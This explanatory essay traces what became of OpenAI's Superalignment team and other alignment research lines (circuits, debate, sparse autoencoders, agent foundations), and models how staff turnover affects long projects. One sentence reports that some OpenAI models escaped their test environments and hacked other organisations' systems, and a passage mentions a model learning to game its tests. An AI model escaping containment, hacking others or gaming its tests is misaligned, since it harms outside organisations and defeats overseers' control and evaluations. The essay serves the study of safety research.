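| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Go from small to large through models of intermediate size | Higher, especially for large models |
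| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First train on the text of the answers, without the ratings | 10 to 20 points higher |

The reward for confidence worked because it let the large model give a different answer when a label was wrong. Without it, the large model often improved at first and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. On the chess puzzles, each model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, so the gap in size between supervisor and student was never very wide. None of the changes helped on every task. Using intermediate models, for example, made little difference on the language questions and none on the chatbot task.

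The chatbot task is the closest of the three to how companies align their products, and it had the worst results. A reward model predicts people's preferences and then guides the chatbot's training. In his talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, shortly before the paper appeared, Burns (2023) called good results on such tasks "a totally open problem".

Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why their good results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, so they may copy a human supervisor more readily than these models copied a small supervisor model. The large models had also already read a lot of human writing, which probably included questions like the ones in the tests. A superhuman model's training text may contain no examples of its most important abilities, which could make them harder to draw out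 with weak labels. As a partial check, the team used an old image classifier to supervise a newer vision model that had never seen a label, and the newer model still did better than its supervisor.

In practice, researchers would also have no correct answers to check a superhuman model against. An audience member asked Burns how anyone would know that such a model had understood its supervisors correctly. Burns suggested checking whether several different ways of answering fit the training labels equally well. If they did, nobody should trust the result. He said that most of this work was still to come.

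The paper is a better handover document than most departing researchers leave behind. It comes with code, some account of what didn't work, and a long list of next steps, such as using children to supervise current models and testing whether a reward model holds up when another model trains against it. Some outsiders continued the work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for instance, provides mathematical bounds on how well a strong model can do, which depend heavily on the quality of its weak supervisor. But outsiders could not get from the paper the team's access to OpenAI's unreleased models and private preference data, or what its members learned about the problem afterwards.

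### The leaders leave

Sutskever stopped leading the team before the paper came out. In November 2023 he and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days after most of the staff rebelled. Sutskever gave up his board seat and never came back to work, although a retention survey would have counted him as an employee for another six months. Some reports said he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing it after Altman's firing.

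Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within hours of each other on 14 May 2024. Sutskever praised the company's leaders and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned. Three days later, he explained that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs in the company.

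Leike joined Anthropic the same month. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, all parts of the Superalignment plan. Anthropic therefore gained someone who knew that plan first-hand, but it did not gain OpenAI's code or data.

Others left over the summer. Goldman's list of departures includes Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who all co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper. Another co-author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, left before the leaders did; OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information. Including Sutskever and Leike, at least six of the paper's 12 authors had left by late August 2024, less than nine months after publication. At OpenAI's usual departure rate, estimated from SignalFire's figures, one or two would have left.

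An earlier group of OpenAI researchers had also shrunk faster than the company-wide figures would suggest. The newsletter Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 co-written by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI. Of the 29 OpenAI authors, only five still worked there in October 2024, although that count may include some people more than once. If two-year retention had stayed at 67%, between 9 and 13 would have remained. Several of the authors had left together to found Anthropic, so these departures were also clustered.

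### What continued at OpenAI

OpenAI had a new leader for alignment within days. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reports that the company made co-founder John Schulman scientific lead for its alignment work. He left for Anthropic in August, after about three months in the role, and has since moved to Thinking Machines. His departure left anyone who remained from Leike's team waiting for a third leader in four months.

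Some of the research continued after these changes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who counted the departures of safety staff, told Goldman that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. As a critic of the company, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much continued. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, so the remaining work may have become harder for outsiders to see.

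A later account supports this. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the Alignment team who joined in January 2025 wrote that there was more safety research than they had expected, but that much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog. OpenAI set up a separate blog for such work in December 2025. Its opening post, *Hello World*, describes research on keeping increasingly capable systems controllable and aligned with human values, especially AI that can improve itself. According to WIRED, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research, was head of alignment by July 2026.

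The idea of an automated researcher also survived, with a different purpose. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2023 team's deadline would have been July 2027. Sutskever and Leike had planned a system that would work on alignment, whereas the new one would choose its own questions and run experiments across AI research in general, with less human supervision. Some people hope that it would also find better alignment methods, but many safety experts worry that such systems could improve AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

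Much less is publicly known about what happened to weak-to-strong generalisation within OpenAI. The best-known follow-up inside a frontier lab came from Anthropic, which set AI agents to work on the problem in 2026. OpenAI still does alignment research, but that doesn't show that anyone there continued this line of work. The company may have pursued it privately or used parts of it in training.

OpenAI's stated approach did change. After Leike's criticism, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn read their statement as a move towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. More recently, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said that responsible development needs a lot of alignment work that is "tightly integrated with model building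 and deployment". OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, partly to support exploratory and theoretical research that might matter if today's methods stop working. Outside researchers can now do some of the long-term thinking that a team like Superalignment might have done, although they usually can't work with OpenAI's most capable models before release.

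### Later reorganisations

Since 2024, OpenAI has repeatedly disbanded or reorganised its other safety teams. In October 2024 Brundage resigned as senior adviser for AGI Readiness, a team that studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. In his farewell message, which Obsolete published, he said that the team's economic researchers would move to the new chief economist and the rest of the team to various other groups. He was also working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment. Having a named team take over specific projects is more of a handover than the Superalignment team seems to have had, at least in public.

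Mission Alignment closed in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, reported that the team had seven members and that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI called it "a support function" to help employees and the public understand that mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* nevertheless calls it Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo says it seems to have been.

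The disagreement may have started with a confusion between OpenAI's Mission Alignment and Alignment teams. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* described Mission Alignment as working to make AI systems safe and consistently aligned with human values, and supported this with a passage that also appears, almost word for word, in the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. The Alignment team was already publishing technical work there before Mission Alignment closed, and OpenAI still had a head of alignment months later. Most of Superalignment's technical research therefore probably did not go to Mission Alignment, so that team's closure is weak evidence of what became of the research.

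The next big change directly affected technical safety work. Johannes Heidecke, who left as head of safety systems in July 2026, had joined OpenAI in 2021 but had held that job only since 2024, when he took over from Lilian Weng. After he left, the safety teams reported to Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems under her. The change may have been smaller than it looked, since safety already reported to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, that spring, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relayed a report in The Information.

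Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, left in the same month. Chloé Bakalar, the company's head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization". This was soon after OpenAI discovered that some of its models had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

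In August, a dispute also arose over Preparedness, the team that assesses whether OpenAI's models pose catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and The Next Web repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI then denied it to The Next Web, saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Both sides agree that separate people now handle the separate risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that improves itself.

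Most of the staff in these teams stayed with their employer under new managers, like the AlphaFold researchers whom DeepMind reassigned. But their priorities changed, and a project can end even when everyone who knows how to continue it still works at the company. The 25 people left in the Superalignment team also faced that risk.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed some safety researchers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the researchers said that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI defended its decision. If the researchers are right, the damage to institutional memory could go beyond the loss of their own knowledge, because a lab cannot learn from problems that its staff are afraid to report.

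### The case for integration

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for putting safety staff closer to the people who build its models. In his memo about the July merger, Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. He said coordination had become harder because the company was training models faster and releasing them more often. A separate safety team that sees a model shortly before release may find a problem too late to fix its cause. Chen has made a similar case for research in general. According to Dataconomy, he told the Financial Times that contact with real products speeds up feedback and makes the science more rigorous.

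Integration could also protect institutional memory by spreading safety knowledge across several model-building teams. The Next Web adds that warnings can get filed with a central risk team and forgotten. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August 2026 because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold, which is some evidence that it could still act on a warning after its changes. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows who made that decision or whether it relied on the Preparedness team's earlier work.

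Critics reply that a safety group inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. The arrangement also creates a problem for a four-year research line, because people who work closely with each new model always have urgent questions to answer and can keep putting off questions about models that don't exist yet. This matters less than in 2023, because models are much more capable and more of the future problems now appear in current ones. But someone still has to be responsible for research that will not help with the next release.

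### Whether the departures ended the programme

OpenAI dissolved the team within days of its leaders' resignations, even though it had found a replacement for Leike almost at once and still had about 25 members of the team. Turnover alone therefore does not explain the end of the programme. The programme was likely to lose at least one leader from the start. If a person at OpenAI had an estimated 45% chance of staying four years, and each leader decided independently, the chance that both would stay for all four years was about 20%. Any company that starts a four-year project under two named people needs a plan for replacing them.

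The programme was also in trouble before Leike left. He said this was because the company had put products ahead of safety and left his team short of compute, and Kahn's sources supported his account. They disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023, and one insisted it had been there from the beginning. If that source is right, losing the leaders can't have caused the original shortage, although it may have made things worse.

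The effect of Sutskever's absence is easier to trace. Kahn's sources said that he was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. He lost that influence in November along with his board seat, and PYMNTS relays a report that his formal departure was the "final straw" for Leike, who was already struggling to get resources. The conflict among OpenAI's leaders probably made it harder for the team to get compute, the shortage helped drive Leike out, and the loss of both men made the team easy to dissolve.

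These sources may not be representative, since people who agree to talk to a reporter about a failed project may be unhappier than those who don't. But under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company, which may have kept other critics quiet. Altman said the company had never enforced this and was changing the terms.

Some people outside OpenAI blamed the team itself. The Decoder discussed the theory that managers had come to see superintelligence as a distant prospect and had therefore cut the team's resources. It quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued that groups convinced of a coming catastrophe grow more extreme until their employer sidelines them. But the same article pointed out that Schulman, whom OpenAI chose to take over the work, expected AGI within a few years. OpenAI would have been unlikely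 to pick him if it considered superintelligence far-fetched.

The shortage may not have been specific to safety, either. Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher who worked on making models more capable, later left OpenAI after its leaders refused his requests for more computing power and staff, according to people close to him. The Financial Times interviewed these people, and Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes them. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also had limited resources. These cases are from a later period, so they don't establish what happened in 2024, but they suggest that any research outside the main line of language models had trouble competing for chips. Unlike the others, the Superalignment team had a public promise from OpenAI of a share.

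The leaders' reasons for leaving also differed. More compute might well have kept Leike, since the lack of it was one of his main complaints. It probably would not have brought back Sutskever, who had tried to remove the chief executive and failed. With Leike, a full team and the promised compute, the programme might have survived without Sutskever. Higher pay or a longer notice period would have helped much less, because neither would have given the researchers the chips to run their experiments.

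## Research lines that moved, continued or were dropped

After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, Jan Leike brought part of the team's plan to Anthropic, and some of his former colleagues seem to have continued similar work at OpenAI. A research line can therefore outlive its team. When people leave, the line may move with its leader to a new employer, or successors may continue it at the old one. It may also end because nobody remaining can do the work, or because the results disappointed the people who did it or paid for it.

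Anyone who wants to protect long projects needs to know which of these happened. Better records and longer handovers can save a research line that would otherwise end for lack of people, but they can't and shouldn't save one that doesn't work. The table lists the public evidence that would point to each outcome.

| Outcome | What the old employer publishes afterwards | What the researchers do afterwards |
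|---|---|---|
| Moves with its leader | Little on the same question | Publish on the same question from a new employer |
| Successors continue it | Work by new authors that builds on the old | The leavers may do anything |
| Ends for lack of people | Nothing, or unfinished work | Those who knew the method have gone, and the employer may have tried to replace them |
| Ends because results disappointed | A negative result, or nothing | People who know the method stay but work on something else |

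Real cases are often mixed. Researchers may leave because they have stopped believing in a project, so a departure shortly before the project ends did not necessarily cause it to end. Papers also appear months after their authors have left, so an employer can seem to be continuing work that it has already stopped. Public explanations may be unreliable, since an employer would usually rather blame the results than admit that it lost the staff. The best evidence of why work stopped is whether people who could have continued it were still there at the time.

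A research line that ends for lack of people is the hardest kind to document, because nobody remains to write about it. None of the four histories below is a clear example of this.

### Circuits: three employers and an abandoned toolkit

Chris Olah's work on the insides of neural networks is the best-known alignment research line to have moved with its leader, and it has moved twice. It began at Google, where Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in 2017. *Feature Visualization* describes a way to find out what a single neuron in an image classifier responds to. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the picture step by step to make the neuron more active, until the picture shows, say, a curved edge or a dog's snout. The result can mislead because it may show only one of several things that activate the neuron, so the article also covers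 ways to generate more varied pictures.

The next paper, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), connected these pictures to the classifier's decisions. In its example, a user could see that the network had detected a floppy ear and how much this raised the probability of the answer "labrador retriever". Google released Lucid, the software library for making the pictures, at the same time.

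Olah moved to OpenAI later in 2018 and led a team there called Clarity. In 2020 the team published its first article on circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that carry out a computation. One circuit combined detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies into a detector for cars. OpenAI also published Microscope, an online collection of pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models, so that other researchers would not have to make their own.

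Olah left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, where the work switched from image classifiers to language models. Anthropic's first paper on circuits in language models appeared in December 2021. By 2025 the team could trace some of the steps a Claude model took to produce an answer. They found, for instance, that the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, calls Anthropic's circuits work "very coherent" compared with other research agendas.

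Some of the team moved as well. Shan Carter, for example, co-wrote papers with Olah at all three companies. The studies of inventors whose collaborators died found that people lose productivity when an established partnership ends. Olah and Carter kept working together, which may be one reason the research continued through two changes of employer.

OpenAI kept working on the subject. In 2023 it used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in its older GPT-2 model, and then to label groups of similar explanations, as Willison describes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, had also written the 2020 circuits article with Olah. So the line moved, but Olah's former colleagues also continued a version of it at OpenAI with a new method. Google regained some of the expertise when Neel Nanda, who had worked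 on circuits with Olah at Anthropic, later joined DeepMind, where he now leads interpretability research.

The tools fared worse than the research. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Google created the public repository for Lucid in January 2018, and its code last changed in February 2023. The index lists the repository as archived, so nobody can submit changes. It shows 85 unresolved issues, but also 656 forks, which are copies that other people made for their own use.

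Lucid had become hard to use well before then. It was written for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and never supported the second, which came out in 2019. According to its documentation, users need to switch back to the first version, and its volunteer maintainers can't offer much technical help. Outside programmers rewrote it for PyTorch, a competing framework, and called their version Lucent. They said they would love to be affiliated with Lucid's developers or OpenAI's Clarity team, but were not.

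The neglect of Lucid mainly affects people who want to repeat or extend the early experiments on image classifiers. They must first revive old software or check that the rewritten version gives the same results. Olah's group could keep using Lucid at OpenAI because Google had released it under an open licence, and most people who study language models would have needed new tools anyway. A change of framework would have broken the library even if Olah had stayed at Google, so his moves did not cause all of the damage. But researchers rarely get credit for maintaining old code, and nobody with a strong interest in Lucid seems to have been left at Google to do it.

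### Debate: a method that was easy to carry

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate at OpenAI in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a human judge, who may know much less than they do. The judge doesn't have to check everything, because each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument. The method depends on the assumption that in such a contest it is easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one.

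Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters took turns revealing pixels that supported their answers. The judge was 59.4% accurate when it saw six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose the six. The experiment showed that competition could produce useful evidence, but it did not test whether people could judge a debate about a difficult question.

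All three authors had left OpenAI by early 2021. Irving went to DeepMind in 2019, and Christiano and a colleague, Beth Barnes, continued the work at OpenAI for a while with human debaters. In late 2020 they described a serious difficulty they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, without either side knowing where. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but lose because they can't point to a faulty step.

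Christiano and Barnes then left as well. Of the research lines in these histories, OpenAI's work on debate comes closest to having ended for lack of people. But OpenAI later trained models to write critiques that help people find flaws in an answer, a simpler idea that needs only one side of a debate. The company may have preferred this to a full debate for reasons unrelated to staffing.

At DeepMind, Irving worked on the theory of debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In 2023 they designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation to win against an opponent with vastly more. Irving moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, and DeepMind continued the research without him. That year its researchers tested debates between strong language models, with weaker models as judges. The judges did better after a debate than after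 hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but they did not always do better than when they answered alone.

Irving kept working with his former colleagues. In 2025 he, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, a new version of debate that responds to the obfuscated arguments problem. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the honest side no longer has to find the exact mistake. They proved that the honest side can win without much more computation than its opponent uses, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Whether real arguments meet that condition is an open question.

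A partial solution to this problem came almost five years later, and the people who worked on the two worked for at least four employers (OpenAI, DeepMind, the UK institute and the research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI). The work continued because Barnes and Christiano had published a clear description of what went wrong. Debate is also unusually easy to carry from one employer to another, because its core is a set of rules and proofs that people can work on without a particular lab's code or unreleased models. The UK institute is also a government body and not a commercial rival of DeepMind, which makes joint papers easier than they would be between two labs.

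Arb Research lists six pieces of work on debate for the year to November 2025. The people named in the entry are from DeepMind and the UK institute, and none are from OpenAI. The compilers warn that leaving someone out is not strong evidence of anything, but the pattern fits a line of research that Irving took with him through two moves and his successors at DeepMind also continued.

### Sparse autoencoders: the same people change direction

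Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a useful comparison because it cut back a large research line without first losing the people who worked on it. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which are networks designed to split a model's internal activity into separate, meaningful features. In 2024 it published more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models for other researchers to use.

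In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues on the team published a post on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose title included the phrases "Negative Results" and "Deprioritising SAE Research". They had looked for a practical task on which SAEs would beat simpler methods. In one test they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. A simple linear probe, which looks for a single direction in the model's raw activity, did better than detectors built from SAE features. This was discouraging because features that really corresponded to the concepts the model uses should have helped most on unfamiliar prompts.

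The timing and the staff list both suggest that the results caused the change. Smith, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan were still publishing from DeepMind later in 2025, on topics such as whether anyone can reliably test a lie detector for AI. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues argued for starting from a concrete safety problem and using whatever tool works. Nobody had to hand anything over, because the people who understood why the method had failed on these tasks also chose the next project.

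The explanation still comes from the team itself, and a team can have other motives, such as wanting to differ from a competitor, but outside evidence gives it some support. In a 2025 paper, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. Other groups found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which counts against the idea that they reveal the model's true building blocks.

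DeepMind cut back its work on sparse coding but did not abandon it, and released another large set of sparse-coding tools, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. Work elsewhere hardly slowed despite the disappointment at DeepMind. Arb Research counts 44 pieces of work on sparse coding in its 2025 review, and estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people work on it. Some of them report successes, for example in steering a model's behaviour when they choose the right features. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work uses a closely related method.

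Someone who joins the team in 2028 can read the published post to learn which tasks the team tried and which simple baseline won, without repeating the work. Most failed experiments leave no such record, and the team probably would not have written this one if all its members had resigned in early 2025.

### Agent foundations: an employer loses hope

Agent foundations is the study of basic questions about agents, such as what it means for a system to have goals, how it should reason about a world that it is part of, and whether it can change its own design without losing its goals. Researchers mostly use mathematics and philosophy and run few experiments. They hope the answers will apply to any powerful AI, however it is built.

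The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, employed the best-known team in this area until the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that month that it had decided to part with the team. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior figures who had set up the team and sponsored it internally, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was progressing so quickly, and had moved on to other priorities. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group under MIRI's legal status with its own restricted funding, but rejected both options.

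This followed several years of declining hope. In 2017 MIRI had started a separate research programme, most of which it kept private. According to MIRI's later account of its strategy, Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was not referring to agent foundations, but both programmes received only smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed fast enough to prevent human extinction. One reader replied that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from doing technical research.

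The decision depended on Soares and Yudkowsky's forecast of how soon superhuman AI would arrive. If they had expected it to take another 30 years, the same results might have been good enough to justify continuing. The case is closest to a line that ends because results disappointed, but the newsletter praised the team's work and did not cite any failed result. A shortage of researchers or money does not explain the decision either. The team's members, including Scott Garrabrant, wanted to continue and planned to do so independently, and a summary posted with MIRI's update at the end of 2024 gives its reserves as enough for two years.

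The decision was hard on the people who did the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for just over a month and did not yet have funding. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and after that he had to apply for grants and look for jobs. Demski was asking for money in the post, but he had little reason to invent the lost research time. A planned ending can therefore interrupt a project well before its final day.

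After MIRI dropped this line of research, the researchers continued it with less security and without a common employer. In December 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues published work on a mathematical framework for cause and effect at different levels of detail, and in 2025 Sam Eisenstat, another member of the former team, published a theory of how concepts form. Demski wrote about when an agent can trust a changed version of itself. Arb Research quotes him describing how his talks with Garrabrant and other colleagues became more concrete in the spring of that year, after a decade in which research partners had tended to drift apart.

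MIRI and OpenAI's Superalignment team had very different budgets and methods, but both depended on one or two senior people to defend them. When Sutskever lost his influence at OpenAI, and when Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI changed their minds, the researchers below them could still do the work but had no one with the power to protect it.

MIRI left less of a public record of its private 2017 programme than DeepMind did of its work on sparse autoencoders. Outsiders know that the programme disappointed MIRI's leaders but not which ideas failed or how. Secrecy may have seemed a sensible way to avoid helping people build dangerous AI faster, but it also means that someone could spend years on the same failed ideas.

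### Why few agendas look inactive

These histories all cover well-known research lines, which people are more likely to rescue or at least write about. Counts for the whole field should give a better idea of how often research stops, but this is hard to work out from the two most useful ones.

Arb Research's 2025 review covers about 70 research agendas and has a "graveyard" for those known to be inactive. Its two entries are the science of evaluations, which aims to make tests of AI systems more rigorous, and half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group. The FAIR entry includes work on JEPA, a type of model that learns to predict abstract descriptions of its input rather than every detail. The review separately lists three organisations that had no public output that year, because its compilers believed they were active in other ways.

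Two out of 70 would be a loss of about 3%, which seems low for a field where people change jobs so often, and even these two lines may not have ended. Yann LeCun, the main advocate of JEPA, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build models of this kind, so his research moved with him. The entry for the science of evaluations links to further work, which suggests that the compilers were not sure it had ended.

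The figure is low mainly because Arb Research defines an agenda loosely, as a group of papers and organisations that share methods, aims or a social circle. An agenda stays active as long as someone publishes something that fits. DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders hardly affects the figure because other groups produce dozens of papers. MIRI dropped agent foundations, but that agenda still counts as active because the review lists ten pieces of work on it. Weak-to-strong generalisation also counts as active, with four papers, although the OpenAI team that started it no longer exists.

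A count of inactive agendas can hide how many groups have stopped work, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of 70 agendas has five groups working on it, and each group independently has a 30% chance of stopping in a given year. On average, 105 of the 350 groups would stop. But an agenda becomes inactive only if all five of its groups stop in the same year, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The expected number of inactive agendas is 0.17, so in most years there would be none. New groups, which the example ignores, would make inactive agendas even rarer.

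The compilers also redraw the categories every year, and they split or merged many of them while writing the 2025 edition. An agenda that is being abandoned can be merged into a broader one without ever being listed in the graveyard, and some papers appear under several headings. The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers searched harder, so an agenda could look more active just because they had found more of its papers. They spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The review is meant to show people what others are working on, and none of this is a serious fault for that purpose. To measure abandonment, someone would have to fix a list of teams and questions in one year and check on each of them later.

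A shortage of people would do the most damage to small agendas. Arb Research's lowest staffing estimate for at least ten agendas is one full-time person. If an agenda does have only one person, that person's resignation could end the work, and the first public sign might be a year with no papers.

### What happened to the share of agent foundations

The change looks much larger in the second count, in which agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences over those years. The paper mainly examines how often safety research deals with racial harm, but it also divides safety papers by topic.

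Although the shares fell sharply, the number of papers did not. The study found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Multiplying these totals by the shares gives the number of papers on each topic, shown here with interpretability for comparison.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations: share | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations: papers | 6 | 8 |
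| Interpretability and understanding: share | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Interpretability and understanding: papers | 19 | 417 |

Agent foundations had six papers in the first year and eight in the last. The total over all six years was 37, with about six a year in between. The subfield stayed roughly the same size while the rest of safety research grew, so its share fell. Interpretability also lost a large part of its share, even though its papers increased more than twentyfold, so a falling share does not show that a field was abandoned.

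The 2020 share is also sensitive to small errors. With only 34 safety papers that year, each one accounts for almost three percentage points. If the language model had put two of the six agent foundations papers under another heading, the share would have been 11.8% instead of 17.6%. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable for this reason. The eight papers in 2025 are also few enough for one or two errors to matter, but no plausible error could bring the 2025 share near the 2020 one.

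It might be fairer to compare agent foundations with all papers accepted at the conferences, which numbered 6,946 in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. Its share of these fell by a little over half, from about 0.09% to about 0.04%, while its share of safety papers fell by a factor of about 28. Most of the apparent collapse comes from the growth of other safety research, especially work on attacking language models and training them to behave.

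The study also covers only main conference papers, leaving out journals, workshops and preprints that never reached one of these conferences. MIRI's researchers published much of their work as preprints and forum posts, so the team could have doubled its output or stopped altogether with little effect on the count. The eight papers in 2025 are therefore poor evidence about what happened after MIRI let the team go.

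Agent foundations' falling share of safety research can still matter, because new researchers have joined other subfields in far greater numbers and a group that produces six to eight conference papers a year has few people who could take over from someone who leaves. If safety research had kept its 2020 proportions, there would have been about 226 papers on agent foundations in 2025. Whether that would have been a good use of so many researchers depends on how promising the questions are and how much time is left to answer them. MIRI's leaders and their former team disagreed on these points.

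## Choosing projects that pay off before leaving

High turnover may also keep researchers from starting long alignment projects. A researcher who expects to leave within two years has a reason to prefer work that takes six months. This loss is hard to detect because a project that nobody started leaves no code to examine and no team to interview.

The incentive can be written as a simple formula, but it is harder to establish whether it changes what alignment researchers do. The closest studies are of biologists, professors and chief executives, and AI researchers have several other good reasons to keep their projects short.

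### What a researcher gives up by leaving

Most of the credit for a research project, including publications, speaking invitations and promotions, comes at the end, mostly to the people who present the finished work. In the first two years of a four-year project, a researcher might build a dataset, train some test models and discover that several promising ideas don't work. This work can be essential to the result, but it is rarely enough for a strong paper.

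A researcher who resigns in the second year keeps their skills, reputation and published work. They lose access to the project's code, data and models, and may not be allowed to share unpublished results with their next employer. Their former colleagues may finish the project and name them as an author, but by then someone else will know the work better and will probably present it.

Portability is the share of a project's value that a researcher can take to their next job. It is high for theoretical work such as AI safety via debate, and low for a study of how one unreleased model learned to game its tests. Publishing results before a project ends increases its portability. OpenAI's Superalignment team published its weak-to-strong paper about five months into a four-year programme, so the authors who left in 2024 already had a finished result.

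Short projects carry much less risk. Someone who completes and publishes a project every year can lose at most a year's work by leaving.

### When the long project is the better choice

Suppose a researcher can do either one four-year project worth 10 or four one-year projects worth 2 each, for a total of 8. These values measure whatever the researcher wants from the work, such as credit. The long project is worth more if finished, but the short ones are worth the same wherever the researcher does them.

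Let p be the chance of staying for all four years and k the portability of the long project. Its expected value to the researcher is

10p + 10k(1 − p)

This is more than 8 when

k > (0.8 − p) / (1 − p)

SignalFire's retention data gives an estimated 45% chance of staying at OpenAI. At that rate, the long project is better for the researcher personally only if they would keep at least about 64% of its value after leaving. With Anthropic's 64% chance of staying, the threshold is about 44%. For a researcher who is at least 80% sure of staying, the long project is better even if they would lose all of its value by leaving.

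The field benefits from a finished project no matter who finishes it, so a choice that is sensible for the researcher can be bad for the field. Suppose the long project is worth 10 when finished, and the researcher has a 45% chance of staying to finish it. If the researcher leaves, they could take 30% of the project's value with them, and colleagues would have an 80% chance of finishing it. The long project is then worth 4.5 + 5.5 × 0.3, or about 6.2, to the researcher, who should choose the short ones. But it is worth 4.5 + 5.5 × 0.8, or 8.9, to the field, which would be better off with the long one.

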